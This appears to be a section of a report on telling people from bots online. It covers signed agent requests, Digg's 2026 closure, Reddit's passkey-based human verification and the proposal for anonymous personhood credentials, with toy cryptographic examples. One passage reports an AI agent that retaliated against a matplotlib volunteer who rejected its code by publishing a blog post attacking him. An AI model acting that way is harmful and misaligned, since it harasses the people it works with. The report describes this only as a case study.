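2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address where the public key can be found. It also has an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead.
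3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website applies its own rules for that address. It may let the agent in, limit how many pages it can request or block it.

The web address is the agent's lasting identifier, so a company can replace its keys without losing the reputation attached to the address. An impostor without the private key can't forge the company's signature. A forum could, for example, let a search engine's crawler read every thread but refuse any posts it tries to submit.

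A valid signature proves that the signer holds a key published at that address. According to the draft, the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't authenticate human users. If thousands of people use the same assistant, its signature could look the same for all of them, so a signed comment wouldn't prove that a particular member had asked for it. A company that gets a bad reputation can publish new keys at a new address and start again.

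DataDome (2026), another seller of bot protection, found in February that 80% of AI agents didn't identify themselves properly. More agents may start signing if websites give signed agents better access, but someone who runs a synthetic persona has good reason not to. Ordinary browsers don't send these signatures either, so an unsigned comment could come from a person or from a program that controls a browser.

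## Digg's closure and Reddit's human verification in 2026

A forum has to decide whose comments and votes to count even when it can't tell a person's browser from an agent's. Digg closed in March 2026, two months after opening to the public, and blamed bots. Twelve days later, its competitor Reddit announced that it would ask suspicious accounts to show that a person was behind them.

### Digg's two months

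Kevin Rose founded Digg in 2004 as a site where people submitted links and voted for the ones they liked. It was very popular for some years, then lost its audience and changed hands several times. In March 2025 Rose bought it back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. Fortune (2025) reported that the new owners wanted AI to "handle the grunt work" so that people could focus on building communities. After months as a closed beta, Digg opened to everyone on 14 January 2026, with communities, comments and votes much like Reddit's.

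Digg expected bots and planned to combine several signs that an account was genuine, according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*. It also planned, perhaps, to make people prove they owned a product before joining certain communities.

Bots arrived within hours of Digg's opening. In a closing letter, chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers immediately noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Search engines treat a link from a long-established site as a recommendation, so a spammer can profit from posting one even if no member clicks it. Staff also began to see AI agents and automated accounts that were more sophisticated than they had expected. They banned tens of thousands of accounts and tried both their own tools and vendors' standard products, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough". On 13 March, 58 days after the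 opening, Digg closed the site and cut its staff to a small team.

Digg's tens of thousands of bans in two months are fewer than Reddit reports on an average day. Without a count of Digg's real members, the number doesn't measure how much of the site was fake, and it leaves out bots that Digg missed. The measures Mezzell listed were bans and detection tools, which don't necessarily require members to prove anything, so Digg's experience is better evidence against relying on detection at a new site than against verification. 9to5Mac, however, concludes that the plan to combine verification cues didn't work.

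### Why votes are easy to fake

Synthetic personas need believable text to post or comment, but not to vote, so a text detector can't catch fake votes. Ordinary members usually can't see who voted, so only the platform can look for patterns such as the same forty accounts always voting together.

A few votes can also have a large effect if they arrive early. In the ranking code that Reddit published until 2017, a post's position in the default list depended on

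$$\log_{10} v+\frac{t}{45{,}000}$$

where *v* is the number of upvotes minus downvotes (if that is at least 1) and *t* is the time of posting in seconds, counted from a fixed date. A post that goes from 1 net vote to 10 gains one point, the same advantage as being 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, newer. Gaining another point takes 90 more votes. The first nine fake votes are thus worth as much as the next ninety, and at about $0.10 per phone verification, nine accounts cost less than a dollar. Reddit may rank posts differently now, and Digg's formula may have been different too, but any list that favours posts with early support has a similar weakness.

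New sites are more exposed to fake votes than old ones. If an operator casts 50 fake votes, they make up 1% of the total on a post with 5,000 real votes, but 71% on a post with 20. A new site also can't use account age to identify suspicious accounts, because every account is new. Once junk reaches the front page, real members have less reason to return, and the share of fake votes rises further.

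### Bots or a weak product

Digg also attributed its closure to weak demand, writing on X that it hadn't "found the right product-market fit yet". Daily Dot reports that Mezzell also blamed the "gravitational pull" of established platforms. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) puts the failure to find a market first and the bots second. Mezzell conceded that Digg was never going to win as an alternative to the sites people already used.

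Blaming bots makes a company look better than admitting that people preferred its competitor. The two explanations overlap, since a site with many loyal members can withstand fake votes that would overwhelm a small one. The bots probably turned a weak launch into a failed one, but nothing Digg published shows that it would have survived without them.

Rose returned to work on Digg full-time in April. In May it reopened as a website that collects news about AI, with Rose as chief executive. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* describes how the site follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, chosen from the network of connections on X. An operator who registers a thousand new accounts gains little influence over this list, but so does an ordinary person who joins, whom the old Digg was meant to give a vote.

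### Reddit's policy of 25 March

Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, so it could not start again with a list of trusted people. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out the new policy in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". The policy treats accounts differently depending on how sure Reddit is that they are automated.

Reddit labels the bots it permits, many of which are useful, such as programs that help moderators with repetitive tasks. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that from 31 March, programs built with Reddit's own developer tools would carry the label "Developer Platform App" on their profiles, and other automated accounts would carry the label "App". Reddit notified accounts it had already identified as automated and asked developers to register the rest. It also said that some developers might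 be paid if they registered by the end of June and moved their bots to its platform. An operator who wants a persona to pass as human won't register it, so the label mainly helps readers recognise bots whose operators disclose them.

Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day that it has identified as harmful bots or spam, often before any user sees them. PPC Land (2026) notes that this is a long-standing rate and not a result of the new policy. The figure doesn't show how many bots remain or how many removals are mistakes. If Reddit catches 99% of harmful bot and spam accounts, it misses about 1,000 a day, and if it catches 90%, it misses about 11,000. If 1% of removals are mistakes, Reddit removes about 1,000 real people's accounts a day.

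The new checks are for accounts between these two groups. Huffman wrote that Reddit would ask for proof only in "rare" cases, when an account seemed "fishy" because it showed signs of automated posting or other bot-like behaviour. One likely target is an AI agent that browses and posts through the website without registering as a bot. Huffman did not list the triggers. A precise list would help operators avoid them, but without one, members can't know which habits might get them flagged.

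Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit would start with checks on the user's own device, such as passkeys and Apple's Face ID. Reddit was also considering World ID, an outside service that scans people's irises to confirm that each is a different person. Huffman called government IDs the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option and said Reddit would use them only where required by law, as under some age-verification laws. He promised that Reddit would not learn a user's real identity from an outside service, and that the service would not learn the user's Reddit username. Accounts that fail a check may face restrictions.

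### What a passkey proves

A *passkey* is a login key that a phone, computer or password manager stores and uses only after its owner unlocks it. It works in five steps:

1. When someone sets up a passkey, their device creates a private key and a matching public key for that account. It gives Reddit the public key and keeps the private one.
2. To check the account later, Reddit sends the device a random number, called a challenge.
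3. The device confirms that the request comes from Reddit's real address and asks the person to unlock it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. It does the comparison itself, so Reddit never receives the fingerprint or face.
4. The device signs the challenge with the private key and returns the signature, with a note that it has verified its user.
5. Reddit checks the signature with the public key.

If Reddit sends the challenge 4, a device using the toy keys from the Privacy Pass example raises it to the power 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Reddit checks it by dividing 16³ = 4,096 by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches the challenge. If the next challenge is 8, the correct signature is 2, so someone who intercepted the 16 can't reuse it. Real passkeys use far larger numbers and usually a different kind of calculation.

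Huffman slightly overstated the case when he told the TBPN podcast that a passkey "actually just proves there's a person there" because someone has to touch or look at the device, as 9to5Mac reports. Reddit receives only a signature and a note that someone did so, and a program that holds the private key can produce both. Web browsers include a simulated passkey device so that developers can test their sites without touching anything. Reddit could require a manufacturer's statement that the key is in genuine hardware, but many passkeys don't come with one, and the requirement would revive the objections to device attestation. PPC Land more accurately calls a passkey a "probabilistic indication" of a human.

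Even a genuine passkey shows only that someone unlocked a device. Because the device creates new keys for each account, Reddit can't tell from the keys that two accounts share a phone. The person who unlocks the device may also have no part in writing the posts, since an agent can keep writing after the check.

The effort a passkey check requires from an operator therefore depends on the number of accounts. The Zurich researchers had 34. At ten seconds per account, one of them could have unlocked a phone for all 34 in under six minutes. Doing the same for 100,000 accounts would take about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. If software can't imitate the device, a passkey check is a serious obstacle for a large spam business but would barely slow someone running a small group of carefully written personas.

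### Why Reddit checks only suspects

Checking everyone would be simpler and would catch personas that never look suspicious, but Reddit would lose about 1.2 million daily users if 1% were unable or unwilling to pass. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026) reports that Ohanian wrote a few days before the announcement that something had to be done about fake content, but doubted that Reddit's users, or even people who only read it, would accept face scans. Face ID keeps face data on the phone, but users asked for a face scan may not know or believe that. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* (2026) points out that people use Reddit to confess secrets, ask about sensitive problems and expose wrongdoing because they can do so anonymously.

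A second check also reduces the harm from a detector's mistakes. In the earlier example, a forum has 1,000,000 accounts, 20,000 of them synthetic, and a detector classifies 98% of each group correctly. Suppose 95% of the real people it flags pass the check, and half the flagged synthetic accounts also pass because their operators unlock a phone for them. These pass rates are invented.

| | Restrict every flagged account | Restrict only those that fail a check |
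|---|---|---|
| Real people restricted | 19,600 | 980 |
| Fake accounts restricted | 19,600 | 9,800 |
| Fake accounts still active | 400 | 10,200 |
| Share of restricted accounts that are fake | 50% | 91% |

The check spares 18,620 people a wrongful restriction, though all 19,600 have to stop and prove they are human. It also leaves 9,800 more fakes active. The 400 fakes that the detector missed stay active with or without the check, because nobody would ask them for proof. The check is worthwhile if most operators can't or won't pass it, and much less so if passing is easy.

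### Why AI-assisted writing stays allowed

Reddit's policy covers who controls an account and does not prohibit AI-assisted writing. Huffman called such writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said the current priority was ensuring that a live human was behind each account. Individual communities can still ban AI text, as r/changemyview does.

A sitewide ban on AI-written text would rely on text detectors, which struggle with short comments and lightly edited posts, and it would punish people who use a model to write in a second language. Huffman argued that voting and volunteer moderation already help Reddit deal with poor writing, because "before there was AI slop, there was slop". That argument is more convincing for dull posts than for deceptive ones, since members may well vote up an invented survivor's story, as the Zurich experiment showed.

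The policy can miss operators who do some of the work by hand. Someone who pastes a model's comments into an ordinary browser a few times a day shows few signs of automation and can unlock a phone on request. Reddit's other rules may still forbid posting this way, but verifying that the person is human won't reveal it.

Reddit also has a commercial interest in whether its users are human, because it sells advertising and licenses its discussions to AI companies. One member of a forum for its shareholders wrote that "the entire value of Reddit data" lies in human opinions. Verification can confirm that an account has a human owner, but that person can still post text written by a model. PPC Land asks what Reddit's data will be worth to marketers if verified people increasingly do so.

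### Complaints from users and moderators

There seems to be no public count of how many accounts Reddit has checked since March, how many failed, or how many of those belonged to real people. The evidence so far is mostly objections to the plan, many of them about false positives. One woman said Instagram had mistaken her account for a bot and kept it closed even after she sent in videos of herself, and that she found no way to appeal to a person. Her case shows why an account's owner might need more than a technical test to correct a mistake. Others said they would leave Reddit if it ever made identity checks compulsory, whatever the technical safeguards. A commenter on Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) wondered how long it would be before everyone had to take the test.

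Reddit also plans to make it easier for members to report suspected bots, and to treat informal remarks, such as a reply that calls someone a bot, as one sign that an account may be automated. Members who know a forum well may notice things that software misses. But a group that dislikes someone's opinions could accuse them of being a bot until Reddit demands proof. Huffman's post described no specific protection against this. A passkey check would take the target a few seconds, but an account whose owner can't complete it could be restricted because of false reports.

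Reddit's volunteer moderators had been complaining about bots long before the new policy. PPC Land dates one dispute to January 2025, when Reddit began letting users hide their posting history. Moderators reported that bot farms used the feature to conceal coordinated accounts. Reddit's software still has access to hidden histories, but members can't compare an account's posts to check for contradictory claims, such as being both a trauma counsellor and a teenager. One moderator proposed that accounts should be at least a year old before they could hide anything, which would make bot farming more expensive. It probably would, but an age requirement alone wouldn't have stopped the operator of the fox8 botnet, most of whose accounts were more than seven years old.

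The new labels could also mark a moderator's account as an app if it runs a script for repetitive moderation work, even if the moderator types every comment by hand. Huffman acknowledged the problem and indicated that Reddit would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those a person still controls. Reddit advises keeping separate accounts for automated and personal use. Each community decides whether to allow AI writing, so volunteer moderators have to enforce any ban, usually without the money for a commercial detector.

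X gave readers more information about every account instead of testing suspicious ones. In November 2025 it began showing the country or region where an account appears to be based, and details such as when the account joined and how often it has changed its username. Users soon found popular accounts that posed as American patriots but seemed to operate from other continents. Unlike a passkey or a text detector, a location label can expose a false biography, and it does not require a face scan. However, it does not show whether software writes the posts, and an operator can route traffic through another country, as the vendors in the Cambridge study already do. An honest person who is travelling or using a VPN may get a misleading label, and even a correct label may be dangerous for a dissident in exile.

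### The plan to require a login

Reddit long let anyone read most of the site without an account. It began to restrict this in July 2026 by requiring a login for "old Reddit", a simpler design that some long-time users prefer. *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe* (Cole K, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that logged-out visits to the old design were "a significant source of abusive scraping and automated traffic". Scraping means copying a site's pages in bulk with software. Cole K asked who the login was meant to protect Reddit from, and why the newer design remained open to people without accounts if safety was the reason. The old design now requires an account more than six months old, which stops a scraper from registering an account and using it there the same day.

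On 29 October Huffman announced that all of Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience". *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026) reports his three reasons. He said that Reddit had grown so large that it was "just not relevant" without personalisation, which works better when the site knows what someone usually reads. He also said that the "vast majority" of unauthorised copying came through logged-out browsing, and that advertisements were a waste of space unless Reddit could match them to people's interests.

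The plan would not completely ban anonymous reading. Reddit intends to test it outside the United States first. Huffman wants to keep the front page open and let people who follow a shared link or a search result see what they came for. When someone asked whether people looking for technical help would keep running into a login prompt, Huffman said Reddit would have to "find the right balance".

McKay thinks such visitors will obviously feel the effects. Many people without accounts add "Reddit" to a web search because they want an answer from a person. Regular members may also log out to keep their reading private, or use a separate account for sensitive subjects. Huffman said Reddit neither knows nor wants to know anyone's real name, and that it chooses advertisements based on the communities people visit. But even without a name, a list of those communities can reveal an illness, a debt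 or a failing marriage. Reddit is bringing back a private mode, which requires its app. Late on the evening of the announcement, Huffman's post had about 200 comments and a score of zero.

Reddit's finances probably matter at least as much to the plan as bots do. Reddit announced it alongside quarterly results showing that search engines were sending fewer visitors, with the number falling by an average of more than a million a week during October. Huffman told shareholders that app users and logged-in users account for more than 80% of the money Reddit makes from its audience. Velasco's *Reddit Will Force Users To Log In As Google AI Cannibalizes Search* (2026) also attributes the plan to lost traffic from Google, while Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) emphasises scraping and automated traffic. Both explanations can be true, since AI companies that copy Reddit's discussions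 without paying also reduce what it can charge for them.

Moderators have reason to doubt that objections will change much. In 2023 Reddit began charging for access to its API, which outside software uses to read and post. Many communities closed in protest, and Reddit forced the largest ones to reopen by threatening to replace their moderators. It made only minor concessions and kept its prices.

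Requiring a login to read posts would do little to remove synthetic personas, because an account already needs to log in to post or vote. It could make personas harder to prepare, since software that profiles or imitates real members needs their old posts. But an operator can still collect those posts through a registered account, and people who now scrape without an account would have a reason to create thousands of them.

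## Personhood credentials, a proposal for anonymous proof of being a person

Reddit's passkey check can confirm that someone unlocked a device, but not whether the same person did so for thirty accounts. With a *personhood credential*, the holder could prove to a site that they are a person who hasn't joined before, without revealing anything else about themselves. Adler and 31 colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and digital identity groups set out the idea in August 2024. They described what such a system must do and compared ways to build it, but did not build one.

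### What the proposal relies on

The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person face to face or break the best cryptography. An *issuer*, such as a government office or a non-profit, would use an offline step to make sure that each applicant is a real person. Cryptography would stop anyone from forging the credential.

Both assumptions need qualifying. An agent can't appear in person, but it can pay someone to do so. DiResta, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, describes agents that already hire people for physical tasks through a service called RentAHuman. The offline step therefore protects a forum only if each person can get very few credentials. That step can also take place before enrolment. For example, an issuer could accept a passport, because its holder once had to appear in person to get it. The issuer should read the signed data on the passport's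 chip, since AI can fake a photo of someone holding an identity card. The cryptography relies on mathematical problems that, as Adler and colleagues point out, no human or AI knew how to solve efficiently as of 2024. Issuers would need a way to replace any scheme that someone later breaks.

Adler and colleagues set two requirements. First, each issuer must give a person at most one credential, since one person could otherwise collect a thousand. The issuer must also either let the credential expire or check from time to time that the same person still holds it. Second, each site must know the holder only by a *service-specific pseudonym*, a code that is always the same for that person on that site. It must be impossible to match this code with the person's code on another site, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. Otherwise, the credential would work like a national identity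 number that every website could read.

Work on the privacy requirement dates to the 1980s, when the cryptographer David Chaum proposed anonymous credentials, which prove one fact about their holder without revealing anything else. He also proposed the blind signatures used in today's Privacy Pass tokens. Designers of digital cash had to stop people from spending the same coin twice while keeping them anonymous. Personhood credentials can use a similar method to stop someone from joining the same site twice.

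### How one person joins two forums

Suppose Ana wants to join a gardening forum and a chess forum that both accept credentials from the same issuer. In one version that Adler and colleagues sketch, the process has four steps:

1. Ana shows the issuer her tax number. The issuer checks that nobody has used this number to enrol before, and marks it as used.
2. Her phone creates a random secret and a matching public key. The issuer adds the key to a list of valid keys, and the secret stays on the phone.
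3. When a forum asks for proof, the phone computes Ana's pseudonym for that forum. It also proves that the pseudonym comes from a secret that matches some key on the list.
4. The forum checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym in its records. If it isn't there, Ana can open an account.

Ana can repeat the last two steps on any site that accepts the credential, without contacting the issuer again. The issuer doesn't need to record which key belongs to which tax number, although the time a key joined the list could reveal the link.

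The phone computes the pseudonym *P* from the secret *s* and the site's name:

$$P=F(s,\text{site})$$

*F* is a one-way function, which means that it is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. One way to build it is to turn the site's name into a number *h* and calculate

$$P=h^{s} \bmod p$$

where *p* is a large prime number and "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. As a toy example, let *p* be 23 and Ana's secret 7. The gardening forum's name becomes the number 2, and the chess forum's becomes 6.

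- Ana joins the gardening forum. Her phone calculates 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. The forum has no member 13, so it opens an account.
- She tries to join again with a new email address and a different browser. The phone calculates 13 again, and the forum refuses.
- She joins the chess forum. Her phone calculates 6⁷ = 279,936, which leaves a remainder of 3. The chess forum has no member 3, so it opens an account.

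If the two forums compare records, they see a 13 and a 3, and nothing in those numbers connects them. As with the earlier toy keys, a real system would use numbers far too large for anyone to find the secret by trial and error.

### Proving it without showing the credential

Nothing so far stops Ana's phone from inventing a new secret each time she wants another account. The phone has to prove that the secret belongs to a key on the issuer's list, but if it showed the key, both forums would see the same one and could link her accounts. A *zero-knowledge proof* solves this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

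It is easiest to start with a version that shows Ana's public key. The key is 8, the remainder when 4⁷ = 16,384 is divided by 23. She wants to prove that she knows the secret number used to compute it, and that the same secret produced the pseudonym 13.

1. Her phone picks a random number, 5. It calculates 4⁵ and 2⁵, which leave remainders of 12 and 9, and sends both remainders to the forum.
2. The forum replies with a random challenge, 3.
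3. The phone multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds its random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. It divides by 11, because the remainders of these powers repeat every 11 steps, and sends the remainder, 4.
4. The forum checks the key. 4⁴ = 256 and 12 × 8³ = 6,144 both leave a remainder of 3, so the phone knows the secret.
5. The forum checks the pseudonym in the same way. 2⁴ = 16 and 9 × 13³ = 19,773 both leave a remainder of 16, so the pseudonym comes from the same secret.

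The exchange doesn't help the forum work out the secret. Someone who knew only the key and the pseudonym could produce the same record by choosing the challenge 3 and the answer 4 first, then working backwards to 12 and 9. The record therefore reveals nothing about the secret beyond what the key and pseudonym already reveal. The exchange convinces the forum only because the forum chose the challenge after receiving the 12 and the 9.

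To hide which key is its own, the phone can run this exchange for every key on the list, faking all but the one for its own key. The forum sends one overall challenge, and the challenges for the individual keys must add up to it. The phone can choose all but one of these in advance, so it must know the secret for at least one key, but the forum can't tell which. This would be slow for a list of a million keys, but newer methods produce much shorter proofs. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites one that lets a phone prove in under a second that it holds a valid digital document.

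The proof hides only the credential, so a site can still record Ana's network address and browser details. Some language models can already recognise long-standing Reddit members from a single comment.

### Banning someone without knowing who they are

If Ana harasses people on the gardening forum, its moderators can ban member 13 without knowing her name. If she returns with a new phone number and another browser but the same credential, her pseudonym is still 13, so they can still keep her out. The chess forum's moderators don't learn about the ban. That protects her privacy, but it also lets her harass people on the chess forum until the moderators there notice.

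The forum can limit her activity in the same way, for instance by accepting only ten posts a day from each pseudonym. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site might also allow each person three accounts that it can't link to each other. It could do this by adding a number from 1 to 3 to the formula, which would give Ana three pseudonyms and no way to make a fourth. A ban would then remove only one of her three accounts. A site that added the current month to the formula could count each voter once a month without building a long-term record of anyone, but its bans would lapse at the end of the month.

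DiResta describes a case in which this kind of ban might have been useful. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him as weak and insecure. The person who ran the agent was hard to trace. If the project had required a personhood credential, it could have banned that person along with any agent they sent later. Shambaugh still wouldn't have known who the person was. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to sue over an agent's actions needs a name, which the credential doesn't provide.

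### What it costs to borrow a thousand people

A credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that this person writes the posts. In *credential lending*, a person sells, rents or hands over their proof of personhood for someone else or a machine to use. Ana could join the gardening forum, give the login to an operator's AI agent and never return. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024) reports that on Idena, an earlier personhood system, "puppeteers" paid participants for access to their secret keys.

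Adler and colleagues expect some people to lend their credentials, and rely on limiting how many accounts each credential can verify on a site to make lending expensive. Without a limit, they expect "authentication farms", where people would verify one account after another and hand them over to bots. This is much the same work as paid CAPTCHA solving, so 1,000 verifications might cost between $1 and $5. With a limit, the operator has to find many different people. The table uses an invented price of $20 for each person to lend every place they can get on one forum.

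| The forum's rule | People needed for 1,000 accounts | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of accounts per credential | 1 | About $1 to $5 |
| One account per credential, one issuer accepted | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| One account per credential, three issuers accepted | 334 | $6,680 |
| Three accounts per credential, three issuers accepted | 112 | $2,240 |

The strictest rule makes the accounts thousands of times more expensive and makes bans more effective. If the forum bans half of the 1,000 accounts each month, the operator has to spend $10,000 to recruit 500 new people. If the forum asked only for a phone number, replacing the same accounts would cost about $50 at the prices in the Cambridge study.

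The real price could be much lower than $20. Adler and colleagues argue that people would want more money for a credential if they could get only one. That seems right for someone who hands over the whole credential, because the buyer could then use it everywhere. But someone who lends only their place on a forum they have never visited gives up nothing they want. The operator could also hire the same 1,000 people for ten forums. If each person still charged $20 in total, an account would cost $2, and the same unlinkability that protects Ana would prevent the forums from discovering the arrangement by comparing pseudonyms.

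Small operations would remain affordable. At $20 a person, the 34 accounts in the Zurich experiment would have cost $680. Adler and colleagues concede that a scammer could let an AI run their one verified dating profile, but argue that they would have less success with one profile than with many at once. The proposal limits how many people an operator can pretend to be, but does little about a single persona.

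The proposal would also let people use the credential openly to vouch for their AI agents, for example on a marketplace where an agent negotiates for its owner. This makes credential lending harder to police. Porcelli, who proposes a related system, admits that it can't distinguish a proof someone has rented out from one they have given to their own assistant. A forum that bans agents would still need to look for other signs of them, such as an account active at all hours.

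### Several issuers, several credentials

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person, to a single global issuer, because people who distrusted a single issuer would have no alternative. Having several issuers raises the limit on how many identities one person can have on a site. Porcelli gives the general rule that if issuer *i* lets each person appear *kᵢ* times on a site, the number of identities *N* that one person can have there is at most the sum of *kᵢ* over all the issuers the site accepts.

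$$N\le\sum_i k_i$$

If the gardening forum accepts three issuers that each allow one identity per person, Ana can enrol with all three and get three secrets, three pseudonyms and three votes. The rule also assumes that every issuer is honest. An issuer that hands out credentials without checking anyone removes the limit on every site that accepts its credentials.

Adler and colleagues reply that three identities per person are far less harmful than a hundred. They suggest that a site could choose issuers that serve different groups, such as residents of two different states, since few people would qualify for both. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also find a private way to check whether someone has already used that card with another issuer. But some people may have chosen one issuer specifically to avoid the other.

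A credential's issuer can also reveal something about the holder. A credential from a small region shows the forum roughly where the holder lives, and *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) warns that a combination of issuers may reveal much more. The paper describes a technique called issuer hiding, in which the holder doesn't reveal which issuer supplied the credential.

### Theft, loss and people left out

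Anyone who copies Ana's secret can pass as her on any site that accepts the credential. They can also find her existing accounts. From her secret, the number 7, a thief or a police officer can calculate that she is member 13 on the gardening forum and member 3 on the chess forum, and can then see what she wrote if they have the forums' records. The mathematics protects her from curious sites and issuers, but not from someone who can make her unlock her phone and then extract the secret.

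If Ana loses her phone, she needs a new credential. A new secret gives her new pseudonyms, so the forums treat her as a stranger and any earlier ban no longer applies. The same would happen at every renewal if the issuer replaced the secret each time. The issuer should cancel the old key, but it can do so only if it kept a record of which key was hers, and a private system should avoid keeping such records. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, security questions and short expiry dates, which limit how long a stolen credential works. They accept that an issuer may choose an imperfect recovery process in exchange for more privacy.

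Vozda, in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Uniqueness for Decentralized Systems*, describes a student prototype that instead derives the code from an identifier in the person's existing credential, which could let the system recognise someone who enrols again. On its own, this would let anyone with a list of these identifiers, such as the government that issued them, calculate everyone's code. To prevent this, a network of servers contributes to the calculation, using a key that no single server holds.

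Other people can't get a credential at all. Adler and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may have trouble obtaining one or keeping it valid. Biometric checks would reach more people, but they sometimes fail. DiResta notes that failures in India's Aadhaar identity system, which uses biometric data for some checks, have reportedly kept people from food rations they were entitled to. If members vouch for each other instead, newcomers and isolated people may have nobody to vouch for them. A forum can include more people by accepting more kinds of issuer, but each kind it adds also lets some people open another account.

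### Who could demand a credential, and who could refuse one

Adler and colleagues want personhood credentials to be optional for ordinary use of a site, but they also give reasons why the credentials may not stay optional. They argue that trustworthy owners will choose to verify their AI agents, so people will become suspicious of unverified agents, which they present as an advantage. The same reasoning applies to people, and they warn that readers may discount what unverified people write or dismiss it as disinformation. It's hard to see how a forum could make its readers suspicious of unverified agents without also making them somewhat suspicious of unverified people.

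A site that accepts the credential may also ask for other personal information. The digital rights group EFF, writing about digital identity in general, points out that places without comprehensive privacy laws put few restrictions on what a site can ask someone to show. A zero-knowledge proof can hide Ana's name, but it can't stop the forum from requiring her to enter it on the next page. Adler and colleagues also worry that a site could trick people into uploading an identity document to "renew" a credential that doesn't require one.

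Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to limiting each person to one identity per application. People often keep separate accounts for different parts of their lives, such as teenagers who have one Instagram account for family and another for friends. According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the ‘best realistic solution’*, Buterin argues that the limit would prevent this, even if a zero-knowledge proof protects the person's name. Biometric Update quotes his fear of a world where all of someone's activity "must de-facto be under a single public identity". He prefers "pluralistic" identity, with no single dominant issuer.

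Buterin's objection is strongest against a system with one issuer and one account per site. Adler and colleagues had already argued for several issuers, allowed for several accounts, and asked whether people should sometimes have a legal right to more than one, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. But if a teenager can have extra accounts for privacy, so can an operator. In the table above, allowing nine accounts per person instead of one cuts the operator's cost by almost 90%.

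Governments are the most likely issuers because they already have lists of people. In an exchange on a web standards mailing list, Hardman (2025) called it "dangerous" to build a system in which proof of personhood is largely assumed to come from governments. Manu Sporny, one of the proposal's 32 co-authors, agreed that governments shouldn't be the only source, but expected them to be a primary one for some time. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile government could withhold credentials from its critics. If the forums those critics use accepted no other issuer, the government could keep them from posting there without identifying any of their posts.

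An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. A forum couldn't detect them, because the privacy that protects Ana means it sees only valid proofs and new pseudonyms. An auditor could compare the number of keys with the number of people eligible, but that would reveal only large frauds. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open software and democratic oversight. These safeguards are reasonable, but they depend on institutions, because cryptography can't show that an issuer checked a real person before adding a key to the list.

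Some of the authors' employers also had an interest in the subject. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led early development of the iris-scanning system World ID. A Tools for Humanity employee helped explain such systems to the authors. The paper discloses these links and says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

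### What potential users say

For *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people in October 2024, nearly all in the United States and Europe. Participants watched a short video explaining the credentials, then discussed using them for banking, healthcare, social media, AI chatbots, government websites and job background checks. They also sketched ways to reduce the risks they had raised and answered a short survey about which issuers and kinds of evidence they preferred.

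Many participants were sceptical because they couldn't judge the risks. One preferred to verify by email because she knew what data that involved, but couldn't assess the privacy promise that came with an iris scan. Others worried about the power of issuers, or about friends and relatives using each other's credentials. Some saw benefits, including a woman who earned money from online surveys and suspected that bots were taking her places, and a gamer who was tired of playing against them.

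Participants trusted government most as an issuer overall, followed by non-profits. They preferred government documents as evidence for most uses, but not for social media or chatbots, where some considered private companies acceptable issuers. One of these participants didn't want to give the government "another layer of surveillance". People may therefore not want the issuer they trust for banking to verify them for an online forum.

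To stop people from lending their credentials, participants suggested regular face or fingerprint scans, checks at random moments and blocks on logins from unfamiliar places. These measures would make it harder to rent out a credential, but they could create records of when and where someone used it, which the proposal is meant to avoid. Another participant wanted several issuers to share everyone's documents so that each could notice misuse by the others. That would create more copies of sensitive data, but Adler and colleagues want issuers to keep as little as possible. People may ask for protections that undo the anonymity unless someone explains the trade-off.

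The study gives good evidence of why people hesitate, but it can't show how many would sign up. It was small, 87% of the participants had a university degree, and 65% had a background in technology. They also discussed a product they couldn't try. The interviewers paired each use with particular kinds of evidence, such as an iris scan for chatbots, which may have influenced the answers.

Larger surveys about age checks suggest that people would resist enrolling with documents. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites one in which two thirds of Americans were uncomfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company. In a British poll, large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age to use social media. A personhood credential would partly answer this objection, since the document would go to the issuer and not to the social media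 company. But people might not see the difference, since many of the interviewees found the technology hard to judge.

### Prototypes and pilots

In a paper from autumn 2026, Porcelli still describes personhood credentials as a concept that has not been deployed. The closest systems in use meet only some of the requirements. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Canadian province of British Columbia was already issuing a similar "Person Credential".

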